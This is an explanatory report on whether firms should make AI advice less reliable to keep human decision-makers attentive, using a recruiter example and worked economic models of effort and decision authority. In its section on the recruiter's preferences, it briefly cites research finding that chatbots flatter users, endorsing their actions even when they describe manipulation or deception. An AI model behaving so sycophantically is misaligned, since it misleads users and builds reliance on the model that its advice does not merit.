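# Should an AI Be Made Less Reliable to Keep People Attentive? Moral Hazard in AI-Assisted Decisions

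## The problem: better advice can mean less human care

Moral hazard, in economics, is the problem that a worker may take less care than the employer wants, because care takes effort and the employer cannot observe it. It can also arise when a person makes decisions with the help of an AI. The better the AI's advice, the less the person gains by checking it, so an organisation that pays for a better AI may get less attention from its staff. Some economists have therefore concluded that the organisation might sometimes do better with a less reliable AI, or with none.

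A firm hires a recruiter to screen applications for a software engineering job. An AI first marks each application for interview or rejection. The recruiter can take the time to read an application and form her own view, or she can quickly copy the AI's verdict. Dell'Acqua, who also ran an experiment with professional recruiters, describes this case in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He observes that firms want recruiters to take the AI's advice into account but stay engaged enough to override it, and these aims conflict. The firm therefore has to decide which AI to install and who should have the final say, given that the recruiter will adjust her own work to whatever it chooses.

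The principal is the firm, which bears the result of the decision and sets up how people make it. The agent is the recruiter, who works on the decision for the firm. (Software developers now use "agent" for AI programs that act on their own, but here it always means the person.) Her effort, written e, is the work she puts into finding out which choice is best. This work is a burden to her, and the firm does not see it. The AI's reliability, written E, is the probability that it identifies the right choice. Decision authority is the right to make the final choice, which the firm can give to the AI (AI authority) or leave with the recruiter (human authority). When better or more confident advice lowers her effort, economists call this effort crowd-out. Degradation means deliberately using a less reliable AI than the best one available, or no AI at all.

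### Why the firm cannot simply watch, and why it keeps a recruiter

The firm can order the recruiter to read every application, but it can't easily check that she did. If her shortlist matches the AI's, she may have read them all and agreed, or she may have opened none. Her results are a poor guide to her effort, because one bad hire may be bad luck and the firm's figures leave out the good applicants she turned down. A recruiting platform can provide some evidence by recording which pages she opened and for how long, but she can leave a page open without reading it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same weakness in industrial control rooms, where a classic way to make operators pay attention to the instruments was to require a written log, even though an operator can copy down the readings without taking them in.

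If the AI were right every time, the firm could do without the recruiter, but it usually has reasons to keep one. One reason, as Dell'Acqua points out, is that workers may know things that a machine lacks or uses less well. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so nobody has written it down in a form a system could learn from. For example, a recruiter may know that the last two people in the job left because of the night calls. Some computer scientists expect deep learning to absorb tacit knowledge too, and Dell'Acqua accepts that the human's effort would no longer matter for performance where that happened.

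Rare failures are another reason people need to stay attentive. Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, gives the example of a car's AI, which sees all the way round the vehicle at once but often handles unusual circumstances, such as an erratic driver nearby, less well than a person does. The person at the wheel is there for those moments, but a long run of uneventful trips is poor preparation for them. Dell'Acqua cites a US federal investigation into a series of crashes, some fatal, involving Tesla's Autopilot.

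The European Commission's *Employment* page on the EU's AI Act lists automated job matching and ranking tools among the high-risk uses of AI. According to the Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable those people to disregard or reverse a system's output and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. American states are moving in a similar direction for public agencies. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as states whose new frameworks include human review, and warns that policymakers may mistake the presence of a human for human judgment. A law can require a recruiter to oversee the tool, but she may still not read the applications.

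### A superior who knows too much

The economic side of the argument predates AI advice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A boss has the formal right to reject a subordinate's proposal, but if she knows little about the matter, she will usually approve it because an alternative chosen blindly might turn out worse. The subordinate then has real authority.

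The boss and her subordinate can both investigate the projects, but doing so takes effort from each of them. When the boss finds out which project suits her best, she picks it, whatever the subordinate has found. His work therefore affects the outcome only when she has learned nothing. If she goes from learning the answer in three cases out of ten to learning it in eight, the number of cases where his research can matter falls from seven to two. The research takes him as much effort as before but is less likely to matter, so he does less of it. A better-informed boss gains control but loses some of her subordinate's initiative, and she can end up better or worse off overall.

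This is the reverse of how people usually think about supervision, and Aghion and Tirole explain the difference. In an ordinary monitoring problem, everybody knows in advance what bad behaviour looks like, such as a taxpayer cheating or a manager embezzling, so closer inspection makes people behave better. In their model, nobody knows the right project until somebody looks for it, and the boss's research replaces the subordinate's instead of testing it. Screening applications resembles both cases. The recruiter's job is to find out who is good, and she has less to add if an AI has probably found out already.

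Aghion and Tirole credit several earlier papers with the idea that too much information can do harm. In one of these, by Cremer, the principal publicly chooses how accurate a technology to use for monitoring the agent, and a more accurate one weakens the agent's incentive to work hard to signal ability. This is close to choosing an AI's reliability for its effect on staff. Committing to such a choice may be easier with an AI than with a boss, because a firm fixes the quality of its AI before the recruiter starts work. A boss who can look into a matter will be tempted to, and in Aghion and Tirole's account it takes overload, urgent deadlines or a reputation for not meddling to stop her. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans later applied the idea to AI in a formal model.

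The basic version of the model in the 1997 paper assumes that the subordinate does not respond to bonuses, so the principal can influence his effort only through information and authority. This assumption matters for what follows because a firm that can pay for care has less reason to encourage it by limiting information.

### The operator who must check a better judge

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, raised a related worry about process plants and flight decks. She wrote that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him, but still leave him the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. One of these is monitoring the automatic system, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. The system is there because it does the job better than the operator. It weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, so he cannot check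 its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge roughly whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is hard to see why he should prefer his own to the computer's.

The recruiter is in the same position if the AI picks engineers better than she does. She has grounds to overrule it only when she has information it lacks, or when it has made an error a person can see.

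Bainbridge also considered a common suggestion for keeping monitors attentive, which is to make the events they watch for more frequent. She thought it would be a mistake to do this by raising the computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting the system. In support, she cited a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid than without it, because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to his workload. The study is evidence about the harm from distrust, but as she reports it, nobody lowered the system's reliability on purpose. It therefore leaves open whether a modest, well-chosen reduction would do the same damage.

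### When checking does not pay, and when people cannot keep it up

Aghion and Tirole's subordinate stops investigating because the effort is no longer worth it to him, whereas Bainbridge's operator may want to keep watching but fail to. The two look alike to the firm because errors get through in both cases.

Dell’Acqua's model gives the plainest picture of rational slackening, in which the agent checks less because checking is not worth its cost to her. Let a correct decision be worth 1 to the recruiter, and let a proper reading of an application cost her C, an amount between 0 and 1/2. Assume that a proper reading always reveals the truth. The AI's signal leaves her with some probability P that the applicant is good. If she follows the signal, she is right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger; if she reads, she is sure to be right and ends up with 1 − C. So she reads only when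 P lies between C and 1 − C, that is, when the AI leaves her in enough doubt. Suppose that half the applicants are good and that C is 0.1. Dell’Acqua's formulas then give these figures:

| Reliability of the AI (E) | Applications the recruiter reads | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin) | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 10% | 0.7% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 25% to 12.5%, the recruiter reads about half as many applications, and the final decisions get worse. Reading less is rational for her, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she loses. The firm bears the errors but not the effort of reading, so it would like her to read more. With a still better AI, the errors fall again, so the argument doesn't show that worse AI is better in general. The perfect score in the top row comes from the assumption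 that a careful reader never errs. Dell'Acqua concedes that this is unrealistic, and says that a more realistic model would still show the dip in the middle, but the unaided human would be less accurate.

Attention can also lapse when checking is worth the effort. Drawing on vigilance studies going back to Mackworth in 1950, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) cite a recent review of occupational research that found an earlier decline, within 5 to 15 minutes, in settings from air traffic control to healthcare. Among lifeguards, experience reduced the decline but never eliminated it. In their view, motivation helps, but only modestly and not reliably. They acknowledge that laboratory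 findings do not always carry over to real work, that experienced operators can partly compensate, and that whether attention has a hard limit remains an open question. The half-hour figure should not be applied directly to the recruiter screening applications, because she sets her own pace and always has something in front of her.

The two causes are hard to tell apart because a more reliable AI can feed both. It makes each check less worthwhile, and it makes errors rarer, which lets people's attention drift. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. That could be a lapse or a sensible choice about where to look. Researchers can try to separate the two by working out how often a person ought to check and comparing that with what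 people do. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did this for a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was, yet participants with constantly and highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. By that measure, at least part of their behaviour was not a rational saving of effort. Spatola's own research also suggests this. People who had come to rely on a system that gave direct answers became worse at spotting even obvious errors, which should take very little effort to check.

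The remedy depends on why attention lapses. A recruiter who slackens because careful reading isn't worth the effort to her will respond if the firm changes her incentives, through a bonus, a penalty or an AI that leaves her more uncertain. Reminding her of automation bias may do little, since she can understand it and still prefer to copy the AI. (The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a related criticism, that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.) A bonus helps much less when an operator can no longer sustain attention. For that problem, Bainbridge called for alarms and, if necessary, alarms on the alarms. Sharpe and colleagues propose that researchers test task rotation, automation that adapts to the operator's state, and monitoring of that state.

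### Five ways to limit an AI

The firm can limit the AI in several different ways to keep the recruiter attentive. It can use no AI, so that she reads every application unaided. It can make the AI less accurate, for instance by spending less on training data, so that she has more reason to check its verdicts. It can also bias the AI towards candidates she would not have chosen. In Miller's example, hiring managers prefer people who look like themselves. If the AI does not share this preference, they may read all the applications so that they can argue for their favourites. An AI of this kind is called antagonistic, and the example shows that a bias against the recruiter's preferences need not be unfair to the applicants.

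The firm can also keep its best AI but withhold the advice in some cases, leaving the recruiter to judge those alone. Or it can plant known mistakes among the real verdicts, check whether she catches them, and remove them before anyone loses an interview because of one.

Only three methods remove the AI or make it worse: going without it, lowering its accuracy, and adding bias. A firm that withholds advice or plants errors still has the full system and can use it wherever it likes, so evidence that either method works is not evidence for using a weaker AI.

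A simpler option is to install the best AI and tell the recruiter that it is mediocre. Her effort depends on how reliable she thinks the AI is, and Dell'Acqua notes that people who underrate an algorithm may do better with it as a result. But she would discover the truth as she saw the AI give correct verdicts, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand what those systems can and cannot do.

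## When a principal gains from a less reliable AI

A firm that deliberately lowers its AI's accuracy accepts fewer right answers to get more work from its staff. It gains only if the extra work is worth more than the lost answers. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, built a model that makes this comparison exact. They started from Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate, and replaced the boss's own research with an AI that investigates at no cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites their result for the claim that an organisation may hold back investment in AI reliability even when the AI predicts better than its staff.

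### One post to fill

Suppose that the recruiter now has a single post to fill from a pool of applicants. One applicant would suit the firm best. Another would suit the recruiter best, perhaps because she would enjoy working with him. Some would be bad hires, and it is also possible to leave the post open. Athey and colleagues call these options projects, and each has a payoff for both sides:

| Choice | Worth to the firm | Worth to the recruiter |
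|---|---|---|
| The firm's favourite | B | βb |
| The recruiter's favourite | αB | b |
| A bad hire | a large loss | a large loss |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

α and β measure alignment. If α is 0.8, the recruiter's favourite is worth 80% as much to the firm as the firm's own favourite. Likewise, β is how much the firm's favourite is worth to the recruiter, as a share of the recruiter's own favourite. Both are greater than 0 and at most 1, so each side would rather have the other's favourite than an empty post. At the start nobody knows which applicant is which, and a bad hire does so much damage that neither side would choose an applicant at random.

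The recruiter investigates with effort e, which ranges from 0 to 1 and equals her probability of learning what each applicant would be worth to her. Effort lowers her payoff by g(e), and each extra bit lowers it by more than the last. The AI learns every applicant's value with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. E is therefore on a different scale from the one in Dell'Acqua's table, where 50% was no better than a coin toss. Here E = 0 means having no AI, and an AI with E = 0.5 finds the firm's favourite half the time and otherwise names nobody.

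Events run in this order:

1. The firm gives the final decision to the AI or to the recruiter. Everyone knows E.
2. The recruiter chooses her effort.
3. The side without the final decision reports what it has found. It may leave things out, but the other side can verify whatever it does report.
4. The side with the final decision chooses.

Under AI authority, the AI's choice stands whenever it has one, and the recruiter's favourite gets the post only when the AI has found nothing. Under human authority it is the other way round. The recruiter hires her own favourite if she has found him, and otherwise takes the AI's suggestion, if there is one, because it is better for her than an empty post. This gives four payoffs:

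| | Firm | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| AI authority | EB + (1 − E)eαB | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |
| Human authority | eαB + (1 − e)EB | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) |

If E = 0.5 and e = 0.4, then under AI authority, the AI fills the post with probability 0.5, the recruiter fills it with probability 0.2, and it stays open with probability 0.3. Under human authority, the recruiter fills it with probability 0.4, the AI fills it with probability 0.3, and it again stays open with probability 0.3. So if effort stayed the same, authority would matter only in the 20% of cases where both the AI and the recruiter have found someone. Aghion and Tirole made the same observation about bosses and subordinates.

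### How effort responds to the AI

Effort does not stay the same, because the recruiter works only until a little more effort would cost her as much as it brings her. Under AI authority, finding her favourite helps her only if the AI has found nothing. That happens with probability 1 − E, and it is worth b to her. She therefore stops at the effort where

(1 − E)b = g′(e),

with g′(e) standing for the cost of a little more effort.

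Under human authority, her finding always counts. But with probability E the AI would have had a suggestion worth βb to her anyway, so what she gains by finding her own favourite is b minus Eβb. She stops where

(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e).

A more reliable AI lowers her effort in both cases. She works at least as hard when she makes the final decision, since β is never above 1, and the difference is largest when she would dislike the AI's choice. For example, if the cost of effort is e²/2, so that g′(e) = e, and b = 1, β = 0.6 and E = 0.5, her effort is 0.5 under AI authority and 0.7 under human authority.

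### Who should have the final decision

The firm wants the AI's choice to stand, because the AI picks the firm's favourite and she picks her own. It also wants her to work. Write e_AI for her effort under AI authority and e_H for her effort under human authority. Subtracting one firm payoff from the other shows that AI authority is at least as good for the firm when

(1 − E)α × e_AI ≥ (α − E) × e_H.

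If E is at least as large as α, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and AI authority is always better for the firm. The recruiter's favourite is then worth no more to the firm than a draw from the AI, so the firm has no reason to let her overrule it. If E is smaller than α, the better arrangement depends on how much less effort she makes when she loses the final say. With α = 0.8, B = 1 and the other numbers as before, the firm gets 0.70 under AI authority and 0.71 under human authority, so it does slightly better by giving the recruiter the final say, even though she will sometimes use it to replace the firm's favourite with her own.

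The working paper's formula for this comparison seems to contain a slip. For the cost function e^(1+γ)/(1+γ), where a larger γ means that effort responds less to incentives, the effort conditions give e_H/e_AI = ((1 − Eβ)/(1 − E))^(1/γ). The working paper has ((1 − E)/(1 − Eβ))^γ, which cannot exceed 1, although Athey and colleagues have just shown that e_H is at least as large as e_AI. At γ = 1 the printed condition reduces to αβ ≤ 1, which is always true. AI authority would then always be the better choice, but the example above shows that it isn't.

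The slip also affects the paper's remark that AI authority is best so long as γ is not too high. Once the ratio is corrected, a high γ favours AI authority, because the recruiter then works almost as hard even when the AI makes the final decision. The corrected condition is still consistent with the broader conclusion that Athey and colleagues state in the abstract of the *AEA Papers and Proceedings* version, that a principal who wants effort from the agent is more likely to give the agent authority.

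In the example, however, the firm would do better with no AI at all than under either arrangement. The recruiter's effort would then be 1, she would always find her favourite, and the firm would get 0.80.

### When a better AI always helps

Under AI authority, a small improvement in the AI lets it settle some cases that it would previously have missed. In each of these, the firm now gets B instead of the αeB it could expect from the recruiter's work, so it gains (1 − αe)B per unit of extra reliability. But the improvement also makes the recruiter work less on every case. This hurts the firm whenever the AI finds nothing, and the loss is α(1 − E)B multiplied by the fall in her effort.

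Proposition 1 in the paper gives two conditions, either of which guarantees that the gain is at least as large as the loss:

- α is low enough; or
- g′(e) / (g″(e)(1 − e)) is no greater than 1, where e is effort under AI authority and g″(e) is the rate at which extra effort becomes more costly.

The condition on α matters because a badly aligned recruiter finds people who are of little use to the firm, so the firm loses little when she stops looking. The other condition depends on how strongly she responds to a better AI. If the marginal cost of effort rises quickly, g″ is large and her effort hardly changes when the AI improves. The term 1 − e matters because a recruiter who already succeeds most of the time leaves few failures for the AI to correct, so even a small drop in her effort can outweigh the benefit of a better AI.

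Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a better AI may help even when neither holds. For AI authority, the effort condition implies that a better AI helps at a particular level of reliability exactly when α(e + g′(e)/g″(e)) ≤ 1. If the effort cost is e²/2, this becomes αe ≤ 1/2, which means that improving the AI helps unless the recruiter already delivers more than half of the most the firm could get in the cases the AI misses. This form of the condition is this report's own derivation from the paper's formulas.

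Athey and colleagues stress that a better AI can hurt the firm even when α = 1 and the recruiter wants exactly the people the firm wants. This happens because she bears the effort and the firm does not. With α = 1, b = 1 and an effort cost of e²/2, the firm gets 1 with no AI and only 0.75 with an AI that succeeds half the time. Only a perfect AI would match the recruiter working alone.

### A worked example

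The paper works with the same cost function to show how the firm's payoff changes with reliability. Under AI authority, the recruiter's effort is b(1 − E). With B = 1, the firm gets

E + αb(1 − E)².

Set α = 0.8 and b = 1. The last column gives the probability that neither the AI nor the recruiter finds anyone.

| Reliability of the AI (E) | Recruiter's effort | Firm's payoff | Post stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
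| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 16% |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.69 | 23% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 19% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |

The firm loses when it brings in a mediocre AI because posts that the recruiter would have filled now stay open. Working alone, she would fill the post every time. At E = 0.375, the AI fills it in 37.5% of cases and she fills it in another 39%. The AI's picks are better than hers, but not by enough to make up for the empty posts. The firm doesn't get back to 0.80 until E = 0.75, when the AI fills most of the posts.

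Athey and colleagues give general formulas for the two turning points. In this example, the firm prefers a lower E whenever E is below 1 − 1/(2α), and may prefer no AI for any E up to 2 − 1/α. They conclude that a principal may want to make the AI less reliable to encourage effort.

The payoff in this example is U-shaped, so the firm's best choice is always either no AI or the best available AI. This conclusion is derived here from the paper's formulas. If the best AI on the market has E = 0.6, the firm gets 0.73 with it and 0.80 without it, so it should use no AI. Cutting E to 0.5 would lower the payoff further, and cutting it to 0.2 would still leave the payoff below 0.80. If the best AI has E = 0.9, the firm should use it as it is, because reducing E to 0.85 lowers the payoff from 0.91 to 0.87.

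A mediocre AI also lowers the firm's payoff when the recruiter makes the final decision. With b = 1, the firm's payoff under human authority is 0.8 − βE(0.8 − E), which is below 0.80 for every AI with E between 0 and 0.8. As Athey and colleagues note, a firm that leaves the decision with the human would employ the AI only once E reaches α. At that point, the firm does even better by giving the AI the final decision.

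### How good the recruiter has to be alone

With b = 1 and the quadratic cost function, the recruiter in the example always finds her favourite when she works without help. The model's general assumptions rule this out because they make the last step to certainty infinitely costly. The example drops that assumption to keep the algebra simple.

In the formula, b is what the recruiter personally gains from finding her favourite. It is also her success rate when she works alone, since her effort without an AI equals b. A recruiter with a lower b may be just as able as the first one but care less about who gets the job. Keeping α at 0.8 and lowering b gives these results, also derived here:

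| Success rate alone (b) | Payoff with no AI | Lowest payoff with an AI | E needed to match no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | no dip | any |

The dip shrinks quickly as b falls. At b = 0.7, the firm's payoff drops by less than 0.01 and recovers once the AI succeeds in about a fifth of cases. At b = 0.6 there is no dip, and the payoff rises with E from 0.48 to 1. A better AI can lower the firm's payoff only if αb > 1/2, meaning that the recruiter, working alone, would give the firm more than half of the best possible payoff.

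In this model, the case for a less reliable AI is strongest for people who do excellent work alone but stop making an effort when an AI shares the job. It is weakest for people who are careless anyway, because they would do little good work without the AI. This goes against the usual worry about moral hazard, which might lead a manager to choose a less reliable AI for the staff she suspects are careless, to keep them attentive.

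Even without a dip, crowd-out reduces the firm's gain from a better AI. At b = 0.6, raising E from 0 to 0.1 lifts the payoff by less than 0.01, because the recruiter's drop in effort offsets nearly all of the improvement. A firm that pays for early, weak versions of an AI may therefore see almost no return and wrongly conclude that the technology doesn't work. Later improvements raise the payoff much more, because there is less human effort left to lose.

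### Whether there is a sweet spot

Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), an account of the paper for general readers with comments from Athey, describes an ideal level of reliability at which an AI makes bad decisions often enough to keep its human coworkers alert. That suggests an AI of middling quality, but in the worked example such an AI is the worst choice. The U-shape holds for every cost function of the form e^(1+γ)/(1+γ). As long as effort stays below 1, the firm's payoff is then E + αb^(1/γ)(1 − E)^(1+1/γ). This curve always bends upwards, so its highest point lies at one end.

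A sweet spot is possible with other costs. Take g(e) = e + (1 − e)ln(1 − e), which meets all the conditions that Athey and colleagues place on the cost of effort, including the infinite cost of certainty. Let the recruiter be well aligned and highly motivated, with α = 0.95 and b = 5. Alone she succeeds 99% of the time, and under AI authority the firm gets:

- 0.944 with no AI;
- 0.946 with E = 0.2;
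- 0.929 with E = 0.6;
- 0.920 with E = 0.8.

If the best available AI has E = 0.8, the firm does best under AI authority by degrading it to about 0.2. Someone working so close to her limit barely reduces her effort when a weak AI joins her, so the AI's few answers are almost entirely a gain. This report also derives this calculation from the paper's formulas. It shows that the sweet spot can exist, but the degraded AI beats no AI by only about 0.0025, and nearly all the benefit comes from getting rid of the better one.

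Effort may also fall in a single step. In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), effort changes abruptly at the level of reliability where the person switches between trusting and distrusting the AI. If effort collapses just above such a level, the firm could do better with an AI slightly below it than with one slightly above it. The case for a modest reduction in quality is strongest here, but the firm would have to know where the threshold is, and it might differ between members of staff.

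### What the result depends on

The order of events matters more than anything else in the model. The recruiter has to choose her effort before she learns whether the AI has found anyone. Suppose instead that the AI runs first and she can see whether it has produced a name. When it has, she can stop. When it hasn't, her work is certain to count, so she works as hard as she would alone. Under AI authority the firm then gets E + αb(1 − E), which rises with E for any α and b below 1. With α = 0.8 and b = 1, an AI with E = 0.375 brings the firm 0.875, where the original order of events brings 0.69. The dip disappears completely. (This is again derived here from the paper's payoffs.)

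So the argument for making an AI less reliable applies only to jobs in which people must pay attention before they know whether the AI will fail. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving lorry whose driver may be better than the system at handling an unusual street layout around construction works. The driver has to be watching already, since there may be no time to start once the system fails. The paper's other example is a tool for filtering job applicants, where a recruiter can usually wait until the tool fails before stepping in.

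A recruiter who can wait may still slacken, because a real AI may put forward the wrong person without any sign of error. The basic model leaves this out. Its AI either finds the firm's favourite or finds nothing, and the recruiter can verify its report without effort, so she puts effort only into her own search. Dell'Acqua's model, in which the AI's verdict may be false, is closer to most uses of AI advice. It also has a dip at middling reliability, so the general idea does not depend on the AI staying silent when it fails, although the particular thresholds in the worked example do.

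Another assumption is that everyone knows how reliable the AI is. If the recruiter misjudges this, she chooses her effort based on what she believes, but the results depend on how reliable the AI actually is. With α = 0.8, b = 1 and a true E of 0.75, the firm's payoff is 0.80 if she judges the AI correctly. It falls to 0.77 if she believes that E is 0.9, and rises to 0.85 if she believes that it is 0.5. Overconfidence in the AI therefore raises the standard it must meet to be worth using.

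Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, build a different model around such mistakes, in which a worker with limited capacity decides how much of it to devote to each project. When the worker judges the AI correctly, a more capable AI always improves the joint result. When the worker overestimates the AI, a more capable one makes the result worse over some range. When the worker underestimates it, the result still improves, but more slowly.

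The two models give different results when people know how good the AI is, because they differ in where the saved effort goes. In Qi and Wang's model, a worker who puts less effort into one project completes more projects. In the model of Athey and colleagues, the recruiter keeps the saved effort for herself and the firm gains nothing from it. Which model fits depends on the job. A recruiter with two hundred vacancies may use the time to fill more of them, while a driver who stops watching the road produces nothing else of value to his employer. A firm that can find other useful work for its staff has much less reason to fear a better AI. Qi and Wang also cite earlier models with contrary results. In one, by Lu and Tomlin, a prediction machine may reduce the effort that managers put into forecasting. In another, by Guan and colleagues, the machine that is most accurate by itself may not give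 the best results once people respond to it.

In the model, the AI costs the firm nothing, however reliable it is. In practice, reliability may require more training data or a more expensive system, so a firm may sensibly choose a less reliable AI to save money. Because the AI in the model is free, a firm that prefers a less reliable one must have some other reason.

The formulas also assume that the recruiter is equally likely to succeed whether or not the AI has failed. But firms often keep people for the cases that machines handle badly, and Athey and colleagues mention the hiring manager who can observe things beyond an applicant's CV. A firm cannot learn from the model whether its recruiter does better or worse on those cases. If she is unusually good at them, her effort is worth more to both her and the firm than the formulas imply, so she has a stronger reason to keep working. If she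 usually fails when the AI does, the firm loses less when she puts in less effort.

The firm also has a timing problem. Once the recruiter has done her work, the firm's payoff rises with E, so it would gain by switching to the best AI it can get. If she expects the switch, she will work less from the start. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model faces the same problem, because she is tempted to look into every matter herself. A firm that has no better AI is therefore in a stronger position than one that has a better AI and promises not to use it.

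Throughout, the recruiter's wage is fixed and she never quits. Athey and colleagues leave out bonuses to focus on who decides and how good the AI is, although Aghion and Tirole had already shown that their own model could be extended to an agent who responds to pay.

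## How the answer depends on whose interests the AI serves

In AI safety research, alignment usually means the relation between an AI and the people who deploy it. The economists Fudenberg and Liang, for instance, use misalignment for the concern that a highly capable AI would pursue goals that conflict with its designer's, possibly without anyone noticing. The hiring example adds two more relations. The recruiter may or may not want the same applicants as the firm, which α measures, and she may or may not like the applicants the AI picks. In the basic model the AI always picks the firm's favourite, so β, that applicant's value to her, also measures how well the AI suits her. The case for a less reliable AI changes with each of these relations, sometimes in an unexpected direction.

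### How closely the recruiter shares the firm's aims

Under AI authority, with b = 1 and an effort cost of e²/2, the firm gets E + α(1 − E)² with an AI and α without one. The firm therefore benefits from the AI only if E ≥ 2 − 1/α.

| α | Payoff with no AI | Lowest payoff with an AI | E needed to match no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | no dip | any |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
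| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 |

The better the recruiter's aims match the firm's, the better the AI has to be for the firm to benefit from it. Her effort under AI authority is 1 − E regardless of α, the value of her favourite to the firm, but the firm loses more from her reduced effort when α is higher. When the firm brings in an AI with E = 0.5, her effort falls from 1 to 0.5, and she fills the post in 25% of cases instead of all of them. The firm loses her choice in 75% of cases and gains the AI's in 50%. If α is 0.5, the firm loses 0.375 and gains 0.5, whereas if α is 1, it loses 0.75 for the same gain.

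Hiring people who believe in the firm's goals raises its payoff at every level of reliability below 1, but it also raises the standard that an AI must meet before it is worth having. It doesn't remove the moral hazard, because α measures only whether employees agree with the firm about who should get the job, not whether they are willing to read two hundred applications.

The bottom row is extreme because a recruiter with b = 1 never fails when she works alone. With b = 0.8, the requirement becomes E ≥ 2 − 1/(0.8α), so an AI with E = 0.75 is good enough even for a perfectly aligned recruiter.

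### How well the AI's choices suit the recruiter

β affects effort only when the recruiter makes the final decision. The AI's suggestion is then her fallback, and the more she likes it, the less she minds failing. With the same cost function, her effort is b(1 − βE).

The next table shows the effect on the firm for α = 0.9, b = 0.8 and E = 0.3. Without AI, the recruiter's effort would be 0.80 and the firm would get 0.72.

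| β | Recruiter's effort | Firm's payoff under human authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

At β = 0, a limiting case that the model formally excludes, the AI's suggestion is worth no more to her than an empty post. Her effort then does not depend on E, and every post the AI fills is a pure gain. As β rises, she becomes more comfortable falling back on the AI, and once β exceeds about 0.42, the firm would be better off without it. So the same AI, with the same reliability and faithfulness to the firm, can help or harm depending on the preferences of the person working with it.

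β also affects who should decide. For the quadratic cost function, the payoffs reduce to a simple rule: human authority beats AI authority only if

(α − β)(α − E) > (1 − α)².

This never holds if β is as high as α. The firm should give the final say to a recruiter if it likes her favourite candidates but she does not much like the firm's favourites. If she would be nearly as happy with the AI's choice, having the final say gives her little reason to work.

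*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a person who chooses between deciding for herself and delegating to a generative AI. In the model, if the AI's bias averages out across problems, people with more unusual preferences are less likely to delegate, because the AI does not tailor its choice to them.

Many chatbots seem to fall at the comfortable end of the scale. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 AI models with human judges and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user described manipulation or deception. This flattery increased users' trust in the AI and their reliance on it. The research measured reliance rather than how carefully people worked, so its results are consistent with the prediction about β but don't test it.

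A firm could not estimate β by asking its staff whether they like the AI, because β concerns only what the AI's choice is worth to the recruiter, and she may enjoy working with an AI whose choices she would hate. In the *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) experiment, people seeking advice preferred an adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended an option those values did not favour. That preference weakened when they considered giving the AI more autonomy, and more of them then chose to use no adviser.

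### Antagonistic AI

If recruiters make less effort when they have a comfortable fallback, the firm could give them a less comfortable one. Athey and colleagues model this by letting the AI depart from the firm's wishes. When the AI finds the applicants' values, it recommends the firm's favourite with probability µ, so a lower µ means a more biased AI. Otherwise it recommends someone worth ᾱB to the firm and β̄b to the recruiter. This person is worth no more to the firm than the recruiter's favourite would be (ᾱ ≤ α), and no more to the recruiter than the firm's favourite would be (β̄ ≤ β).

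Suppose α = β = 0.9, b = 0.8 and E = 0.3, and the recruiter has the final say. The antagonistic AI in the last row always suggests an applicant worth 0.8 to the firm and nothing to the recruiter.

| Whom the AI suggests | Recruiter's effort | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no AI) | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| The recruiter's own favourite | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| The firm's favourite | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| An applicant she does not want | 0.80 | 0.77 |

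Only the antagonistic AI gives the firm a higher payoff than having no AI. The recruiter's own work brings in 0.72, and in the 6% of cases where she fails and the AI succeeds, the firm gets an applicant worth 0.8. If the unbiased AI made the final decision instead, the payoff would again be only about 0.65. Giving a biased AI that authority would lower the payoff to 0.59, because the recruiter's effort would not respond to whom the AI picks.

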